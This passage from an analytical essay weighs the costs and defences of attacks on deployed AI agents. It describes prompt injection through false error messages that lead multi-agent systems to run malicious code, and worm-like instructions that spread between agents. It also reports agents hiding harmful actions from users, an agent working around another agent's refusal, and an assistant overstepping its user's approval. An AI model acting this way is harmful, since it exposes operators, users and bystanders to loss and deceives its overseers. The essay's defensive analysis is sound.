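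Whether an attack is worth spreading depends on the cost of adapting it. Suppose the attack on the garden shop took $500 to develop, and 1,000 other shops use the same model. If the unchanged attack works on 22% of them, the attacker compromises 220 shops for about $2.30 each, ignoring the cost of attempts. If he spends $50 adapting it to each shop and succeeds at 57%, each success costs about $89. That is too much for a small refund but cheap for access to a company's records. But many shops buy the same support software, so one adaptation may work on all of that supplier's customers.

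Small operators therefore can't assume that attackers will overlook them. Someone may develop an attack on a larger company and then try it on everyone who uses the same model and software.

### Instructions that pass between agents

Some systems divide their work among several agents. One agent, the orchestrator, decides what to do next and gives tasks to the others, which might read files, browse the web or run code. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, COLM 2025) describes attacks on systems of this kind.

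1. The user asks the system to show him a file.
2. The file-reading agent opens it and finds a false error message, which claims that the system must run the file in order to read it.
3. The agent reports this error to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator tells another agent to run the file.
5. The program in the file gives the attacker control of the computer.

The orchestrator is another confused deputy. It receives the attacker's instruction as a report from one of its own agents, so it treats the report as a real problem to solve.

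Triedman and colleagues tested three free frameworks with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models. They used three false error messages and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. In the main test, the attack began with a malicious web page.

| System | False error on a web page | Ordinary planted instructions |
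|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 64% | Not reported |
| AutoGen, agents take turns | 58% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% |

These are the paper's averages over the models. For every system except Crew AI, they are lower than a simple mean of the per-model rates, which would put the range at roughly 49 to 77%. The low rates for ordinary planted text come from three existing templates, so better-written text might have succeeded more often.

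The results for GPT-4o show why testing one model by itself can mislead. When a user directly asked for the malicious program, systems built on GPT-4o never ran it and refused outright 72% of the time. With the false error, systems built on the same model ran it in 58 to 90% of trials. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version with a warning not to run it, and a third agent then ran it.

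The models date from 2024, and both models and frameworks have changed since, so the rates don't apply to current systems. All the agents in each system also worked for the same user, so the rates don't show whether an attack could spread from one user's agent to another's.

AgentWorm is a newer test of that danger. Zhang and colleagues ran separate OpenClaw agents that could communicate only through a shared message channel. An infected agent gets another agent to add the attacker's instructions to its own start-up file. The second agent then follows the instructions whenever it restarts, and passes them to other agents it communicates with. The researchers counted a trial as successful only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the attacker's task and passed the instructions on.

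The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Success rates ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. The attack worked in 82% of trials through a malicious add-on, 55% through a plain message and 51% through a web page. The researchers followed 90 chains of infection for up to five steps. Chains averaged 4.8 steps with the add-on, 4.1 with the web page and 3.0 with plain messages, which became vaguer as each agent rephrased them.

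The researchers infected the first agent themselves and installed some of the add-ons in advance. The test channel lacked the other traffic and human readers that a real channel would have. The researchers expect a real attack to spread more slowly and succeed less often, and they don't report any outbreak. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also studies how instructions can spread through files that agents reload, including across different agent platforms.

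Zhang and colleagues nevertheless project that the attack could infect about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents even if all of them used the most resistant model tested. The projection assumes that each agent contacts five others in every cycle of interaction and that owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. A simple condition shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose an infected agent contacts k others per cycle, infects each with probability s, and owners clean a share r of infected agents. While infections are still rare, the number of infected agents grows if

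(1 + ks)(1 − r) > 1

| Agents contacted per cycle (k) | Success rate needed if owners clean 5% | Success rate needed if owners clean 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 5.3% | Cannot grow |
| 0.1 | 53% | Cannot grow |

If agents contact five others per cycle, an attack could spread even with a success rate far below the 63% measured in the laboratory. If an agent contacts only one other every ten cycles, 63% is barely enough. The garden shop's agent talks to people and a parcel tracker, so it could hardly spread anything today. That would change if customers began sending their own agents to the chat.

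### What to record for each agent

A threat model that accounts for repurposing should record five things about each agent: who can reach it, what it may do, who pays, who is harmed, and who can see the repurposing happen. The table gives examples for the garden shop's agent, a coding agent on an employee's computer, and a company's own model server left open to the internet.

| | Shop's support agent | Employee's coding agent | Open model server |
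|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it | Anyone who opens the chat, posts a review or emails support; the parcel tracker's owner | Anyone who writes code, web pages or add-ons that it reads | Anyone on the internet |
| What it may do | Look up orders, refund up to £50, send email | Run commands and use keys stored on the computer | Produce text |
| Who pays | The shop | The employer | The company, in electricity and computing time |
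| Who is harmed | The shop, its customers and anyone who gets a false email | The employer and people who use its software | The company and the targets of any attack run on the server |
| Who can see it | The provider sees the requests; the shop sees the refunds | The employee, if he reads the log | Nobody, unless the company keeps a log |

People can reach an agent by writing what it reads, supplying its tools or running other agents that talk to it. What the agent can do depends on what its tools accept, regardless of its instructions. The threat model should estimate costs to whoever pays for the agent by how much an attacker could use before reaching a limit or being noticed. It should also cover people who have never used the agent, since they may suffer most and cannot switch it off.

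Users often can't reliably tell whether their agent has been attacked. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attackers usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and conceal it from the user in its final answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its answer also met the contest's conditions about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. An operator should record who checks the agent's actions and how soon, because the agent's account of its work may leave out the attack.

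Someone also has to update the record when the agent gets a new tool or a new group of users, since a new permission made Tymshare's compiler dangerous.

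## Which defences are worth their cost

An operator can put a rough price on each way of misusing its agent:

expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate × harm per success

The operator should work out the harm to itself and the harm to everyone else separately. A defence is worth buying if it reduces the yearly loss by more than it costs, including the cost of turning away honest customers.

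### Three agents ranked twice

The numbers in these three cases are invented to show the method.

A restaurant has a support bot with no tools. Someone connects a coding program to it and sends 200,000 requests in a year, each costing the restaurant half a cent. The restaurant pays for every answer, useful or not, so the success rate for calculating its losses is 100%.

A software company runs a browsing agent that is logged in to its users' shopping accounts. The agent reads planted text 5,000 times a year and buys the attacker's product 2% of the time. Each purchase costs the user $50 and the company $4 to deal with the complaint.

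A clinic's agent can edit medication lists. Strangers try 500 times a year to add a false entry, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. Correcting a false entry costs $20 in staff time. As in the earlier example, one false entry in ten leads to $20,000 in hospital costs, so harm to patients averages $2,000 per false entry.

| Agent | Successes a year | Loss to the operator | Loss to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
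| Restaurant bot | 200,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Browsing agent | 100 | $400 | $5,000 | $5,400 |
| Clinic's agent | 5 | $100 | $10,000 | $10,100 |

If we count only the operators' own losses, the restaurant has the biggest problem and the clinic has the smallest. The order reverses if we also count harm to others.

The number of attempts is the hardest figure to estimate, but the clinic's agent would still cost more in total than the restaurant bot if strangers made only 50 attempts a year, a tenth of the assumed number.

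The average also doesn't show what kind of harm is done. At the clinic, the loss means that about one patient every two years gets the wrong treatment. A clinic might reasonably spend more than $10,000 a year to prevent that, because money can't always make up for an injury.

### What a check on every request has to cost the attacker

Someone who resells stolen answers will stop when an answer costs more to get than it sells for. Vercel's documentation chat cost about $0.0053 per request, so a reseller who charges 5 to 10% of list price takes in $0.00027 to $0.00053 per request. A check ends that business if getting past it costs more than this per request, or slightly less if the reseller also pays for proxies.

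| What the freeloader does with an answer | Its value to him on Vercel's chat | Its value if the prompt costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resells it at 5 to 10% of list price | $0.00027–$0.00053 | $0.10–$0.20 |
| Resells it at silver.inc's prices, 40 to 60% of list | $0.0021–$0.0032 | $0.80–$1.20 |
| Uses it himself | Up to $0.0053 | Up to $2 |

A check that stops only the cheapest resale may not stop someone who wants the answers for his own use and would otherwise have paid list price. It also won't stop someone who types questions into the chat by hand, since he isn't a bot.

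Vercel argues that the check has to run on every request, because an attacker who passes it once per session can spread the cost over all his later requests. The arithmetic supports this. If he sends 200,000 requests after one check, passing it would have to cost him between $53 and $107 to make the cheapest resale unprofitable.

Vercel says that defeating its BotID check on every call isn't worthwhile, even when inference is expensive, but it doesn't report what doing so costs. An attacker who gets $2 prompts for free could afford to spend a lot on getting past the check each time.

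The cost of getting past a check may also be mostly one-time. On 195 of the 1,588 inference paths that Hou and colleagues traced, the adapter already had code to deal with access challenges. Once a developer has written such code, it adds little to the cost of each request unless the challenge keeps changing. According to Vercel's documentation, BotID changes its detection methods on every page load for this reason. BotID also relies on signals from the visitor's browser, whereas 1,322 of the paths send requests without one. Those adapters would probably need a real browser to get through, which would add computing costs.

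The check also costs the operator money. BotID's basic level is free, but the more thorough level that Vercel uses on its own chat costs $1 per 1,000 checks on its standard paid plan. That is 0.1 cents per request, nearly a fifth of what the chat spent on inference.

If the chat normally gets a tenth of its peak traffic around the clock, it handles about 187,000 requests a day. A customer with the same traffic would pay about $68,000 a year to check them all. The bot requests that Vercel counted in April would have cost at most about $5,000, so the check wouldn't be worth buying if that were the only attack it prevented. It would pay for itself if it prevented about eight days of abuse at the peak rate. An operator with a cheap model could save money by using the paid check only when traffic is unusually high, but would then miss freeloaders who send requests slowly. An operator whose prompts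 cost $2 each might as well run the check all the time, because it adds only 0.05% to the cost.

### Spending caps and narrower answers

A spending cap limits the loss even if every check fails. But a single cap for the whole service also lets an attacker shut out customers. At the peak rate, Vercel's chat would have cost about $7 a minute. The attack would have used up a cap of $2,000 a day, about twice the normal bill, in under five hours, and real visitors would have had no chat for the rest of the day.

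Other automated work that relies on the same model access would stop too, as Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) points out. Auth0, which sells login and access software, recommends a separate key for each application, restricted to what that application needs. If each key has its own cap, the operator can keep its other services running when one key reaches its limit. A thief also gets less from a restricted key, because he can't use it to run the most expensive models.

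If METR had been able to set a cap of $5,000 a day, the three-week theft would have cost about $105,000 instead of $600,000. But a low cap could have interrupted METR's own large evaluations.

Caps on individual accounts are easier to get round, since one person can open many accounts. Hou and colleagues cite an analysis in which the payments company Stripe suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies. They also cite a case in which attackers created thousands of accounts at the coding-tool company Kilo Code to claim free credits, then resold the accounts or the model use.

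Operators can also restrict what the bot will answer. The people CIO interviewed suggested several ways to do this, all with drawbacks.

| Restriction | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Answer only questions about the business | Genuine questions are hard to define, and the model may ignore the rule |
| Limit the length of answers | Freeloaders can split a task into parts, and customers with complicated questions get cut off |
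| Have another model review each question | Adds tokens and possibly delay |
| Use a small model that knows only one subject | The most expensive option, according to Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester |

Limiting the length of answers saves money only if it makes the visitor give up, and it can raise the bill if the visitor persists. Suppose the garden shop's agent writes a 2,000-token program in one answer. At $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the shop pays about 1.3 cents. If the shop limits answers to 200 tokens and the visitor asks for the program in ten parts, the model has to read the 3,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions ten times. The shop then pays at least 4 cents, before any discount for repeated text.

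Gary Longsine of Intrinsic Security suggested running the reviewing model at the same time as the main one to avoid a delay. That reduces the savings, because the main model starts answering questions that the reviewer may reject.

### Token budgets in *Bounded Autonomy*

A finer-grained cap gives each part of a task its own allowance. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for agents that use tools.

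1. Before the agent starts, the operator's software divides the task into fixed subtasks. Each has a list of allowed tools and a test for whether the agent has finished.
2. Each subtask gets one token budget, based on how much the agent needed in normal runs.
3. Before each call to the model, the software sets aside the most that the call could cost. If the budget can't cover it, the call doesn't go ahead.
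4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the software can try to resume it from a confirmed state. It pays for this from a shared reserve that it never refills.

The model can't give itself more tokens because separate software keeps the accounts.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks, including airline, retail, telecom and banking work. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but no budgets. Without an attack, agents using Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks either way, and agents using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 86% with budgets and 83% without. Overall token use changed by less than 2%. The differences were larger for some kinds of work. With Qwen, for example, budgets raised token use on telecom tasks by 9.1% and lowered success on retail tasks by five percentage points.

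The researchers then used malicious tool replies to waste the agent's tokens. The table shows the strongest version of each attack on Qwen.

| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens per task with budgets | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One huge tool reply | 913,000 | 211,000 | −3 points |
| Up to four padded replies that stay in the conversation | 275,000 | 213,000 | −14 points (57% to 43%) |
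| Four false timeout errors | 218,000 | 207,000 | +5 points (43% to 48%) |

Whether the budgets are worth having depends on what a failed task costs. At $1 per million tokens, they save about 6 cents per task in the attack with padded replies, but 14 more tasks in every 100 fail. If each failure costs the operator more than about 44 cents, for instance because an employee has to take over, the budgets lose money. Against one huge reply, they save about 70 cents per task, and a failure would have to cost more than $23 to cancel that saving.

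Across all strengths of attack, agents completed 55 to 64% of tasks with the reserve for resuming subtasks and 21 to 31% without it. An operator who stops an agent at its limit without this reserve will therefore control the bill but leave many customers without help.

The tested attacks only waste tokens, so the tests don't show whether budgets would stop someone from getting useful work out of an agent. A small hidden task, like the exam questions in LeechHijack, might fit within a budget that leaves room for difficult work. The system also requires the operator to know the subtasks in advance, which is realistic for a support agent that handles refunds and deliveries, but not for a browsing agent that people can use for any task.

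### Limiting what the agent can do

Checking an agent's permissions each time it uses a tool needs no model and costs almost nothing to run. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint advice published in May by six security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical support agent that looks up customers' accounts. The agent's software checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who later takes control of a third-party scheduling tool can use those old permissions to reach sensitive account functions, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at each tool use would make this attack much harder.

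There is better evidence for putting rules in software than for writing them in the agent's instructions. A fixed rule made no mistakes in the medical-records test described earlier, although the researchers had designed it to fit the test. IBM's simulated support agents still broke their rules within four attempts in most cases when researchers strengthened only the wording of the instructions.

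Rules in software can prevent accidents as well as attacks. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. Nobody had attacked the assistant, and its user hadn't approved this. If the booking system had let customers change only their own bookings, neither the assistant nor an attacker could have removed someone else from the list.

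But removing a permission can make an agent less useful. Suppose 1,000 of the clinic's patients ask its agent each year to make genuine changes to their medication lists. The clinic could remove the agent's editing tool and have staff make these changes, or let the agent prepare each change for a clinician to approve. Staff time costs $1 a minute, a change made by hand takes five minutes, and an approval takes two.

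| Defence | Harm prevented each year | Staff cost each year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff make every change | $10,100 | $5,000 | $5,100 |
| Clinician approves, and catches 90% of false entries | $9,090 | $2,000 | $7,090 |
| Clinician approves, and catches 40% of false entries | $4,040 | $2,000 | $2,040 |

This assumes that staff who make changes by hand check who is asking. Approval is the better choice if the clinician catches more than about 70% of false entries. Someone who approves changes without reading them won't catch that many, so the clinic should test its reviewers with a few deliberate errors.

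Asking people to confirm everything is wasteful. Suppose the browsing agent's users make 500,000 purchases a year and take five seconds to confirm each one. The confirmations would take nearly 700 hours, worth about $6,900 at $10 an hour, and prevent at most $5,400 of harm. The company could instead ask only about large purchases and unfamiliar sellers. The agencies similarly recommend human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as before an agent deletes critical records, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

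The confirmation message should come from ordinary software and show the actual product, price and recipient. If the agent writes the message, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to control the message too.

### Checking tools and the work they cause

In the earlier parcel-tracker example, hidden exam questions cost each shop about 7 cents a day, or $25 a year. An hour of staff time to inspect the tracker would probably cost more. The risk that a tool might steal keys or customer records is a better reason to inspect it.

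About 2% of the OpenClaw add-ons in the audit described earlier were probably malicious, so an operator who chose ten at random would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one malicious add-on. Most people don't choose at random, but the rate is high enough to justify inspecting an add-on before giving it access to anything valuable. Operators should also keep their keys where the add-on can't read them, in case the inspection misses something.

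An inspection covers only the version of a tool that the operator checked. The operator can keep a tool on their own computer at that version until someone has checked the next one. But if the tool runs on its author's server, the author can change it without the operator knowing, so the operator has to monitor what passes between the agent and the tool.

The parcel tracker, for instance, needs only a parcel number. The garden shop can set its software to send the tracker only numbers from the shop's own records, so the answer to an exam question never reaches the tracker's owner. This costs little and doesn't inconvenience customers. The shop would still pay for the model's work on the question, but the tracker's owner would have no reason to keep asking.

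Tools that search the web or summarise documents need free text, so this rule won't work for them. The operator can still record how many calls and tokens follow each tool's replies and look into any tool that causes unusually long tasks. Having a model read the logs is less dependable. In the LeechHijack experiments, a model doing this missed most of the attacks on one agent.

### When to put up with freeloaders

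*This problem might not need a solution*, a Computerworld commentary from April 2026, argues for tolerating off-topic requests because they may be rare and cheap, while every proposed fix has serious drawbacks. In its example, a customer who has booked a restaurant table for 12 pastes in the special diets of seven guests and asks the bot to compare them with the ingredients of every dish. Answering uses a lot of tokens, but a good answer might win a loyal customer. A filter that looks for long or unusual requests could easily block this one.

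The garden shop's numbers support this argument. If 5% of its 10,000 monthly sessions come from people asking coding questions, the extra cost is at most about $22.50 a month. A filter that stops all of them still loses money if it drives away two honest customers a month, each worth $15 in profit, out of 9,500 honest sessions. Few filters are that accurate, although some customers who are wrongly blocked would rephrase their question instead of leaving.

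Tolerating stray requests makes less sense when a program sends them, since one keen developer could double the shop's monthly bill. A limit of a few thousand tokens per message would stop him but still allow the restaurant customer's list of diets. Tolerance also makes less sense for an operator with an expensive model, because even a few dozen stray requests can be costly.

The argument also doesn't extend to what an agent is authorised to do. Justin St-Maurice, who doubted that freeloading was common, told CIO that a bot willing to write code raises the question of what else it would do for a stranger. An off-topic answer doesn't prove that the bot would pay a false refund, because the refund tool may have its own rules. But it does show, at little cost, that the written instructions don't hold, so the operator should check what the tools would accept.

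An operator may accept its own losses, but a clinic has no right to accept injuries on its patients' behalf. The commentator wouldn't defend that either. He opposes letting companies use autonomous agents at all for now, and considers models' false statements a serious problem even in customer chats.

### Who has a reason to act

The party that could prevent the harm most cheaply often isn't the one that pays for it.

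| Party | What it can do | Why it may not bother |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Restrict tools, cap spending, require approval | Other people may bear most of the harm |
| Model provider | Set rate limits, cancel stolen keys, spot unusual use | Gets paid for stolen use unless it refunds the customer |
| Tool author | Secure the tool and explain what it does | May give the tool away for free, or may be the attacker |
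| Victim | Complain or sue | Can't change the agent and may not know it was involved |

The restaurant bears the whole $1,000 loss, so it has a good reason to prevent it. Preventing the attacks would save the clinic only $100 a year. If an approval step costs $5,000 to build, the clinic would need 50 years to recover that money, even before paying for the approvals. Patients would save up to $10,000 a year, but they don't decide which software the clinic buys. Security companies can therefore expect more demand for products that reduce an operator's model bill than for products that protect other people.

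The browsing agent has a similar problem. An online marketplace could delete reviews that contain instructions for agents, but it may earn the same commission whichever hose the agent buys. It would have a stronger reason to act if users returned the goods or stopped trusting the site.

Model providers can lose from theft as well as gain. A company that offers a free assistant pays for the inference that freeloaders use. A provider that charges customers for stolen use may lose them, and the thief takes up computing capacity that others could have used.

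### Contract terms, refunds, liability and official advice

Contract terms take little effort to write, but freeloading projects keep appearing even though almost all the services they use prohibit some part of what they do. Hou and colleagues suggest that providers address automated access and relays more explicitly in their terms, but this is unlikely to deter someone who can just open another account.

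Removing the adapters from public view may do more, because newcomers would then have to write their own instead of copying one. Hou and colleagues reported all 513 projects to GitHub. They had already found warnings about malicious content on two of the project pages, which GitHub showed only to logged-in users. But people who already have a copy of an adapter can keep using it and publish it elsewhere.

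Refunds move the loss from the customer to the provider, who is often better placed to notice a stolen key. Victims can't count on a refund, as the Mexican developers' wait for relief from Google showed. A provider that always refunds stolen use has a reason to detect it quickly, but its customers have less reason to look after their keys. One compromise that would give both a financial reason to be careful is for the customer to set a monthly cap and pay for stolen use up to that amount, while the provider pays for anything above it.

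A refund for tokens doesn't compensate a patient or someone who believes a fraudulent email. Liability can cover those losses by making the operator pay for harm to other people. If the clinic had to compensate its patients in full, its own expected loss would rise from $100 to $10,100 a year, and a $5,000 approval step would pay for itself within a year. In practice the effect would be weaker, because many patients would never learn that an agent had changed their records, and others couldn't prove that the change had harmed them.

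Before agents were common, CFPB (2023), a report on banks' chatbots by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated that a chatbot must comply with the same federal consumer financial laws as the process it replaces. Under that principle, a bank can't avoid a duty to its customers by handing the work to a model. It doesn't settle how the bank, its model provider and the author of a faulty tool should divide the loss. Tool authors may be anonymous or have no money, so the operator who installed the tool may be the only one worth suing.

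Official advice became more specific between 2025 and 2026. In December 2025, David C advised limiting what a confused model could do. In May 2026, the six agencies went further: they advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and suggested considering whether a simpler solution would do. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, continuous monitoring and checks on third-party tools.

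This advice fits the ranking that includes harm to others. A restaurant bot without tools would pass the agencies' test, but a clinic's agent that edits medication lists on its own would not. However, operators can ignore the advice without penalty, and the clinic has little of its own money at stake. Operators would have a stronger reason to follow the advice if courts or insurers treated it as the standard of reasonable care, because a clinic that ignored it could then have to pay for its patients' injuries.
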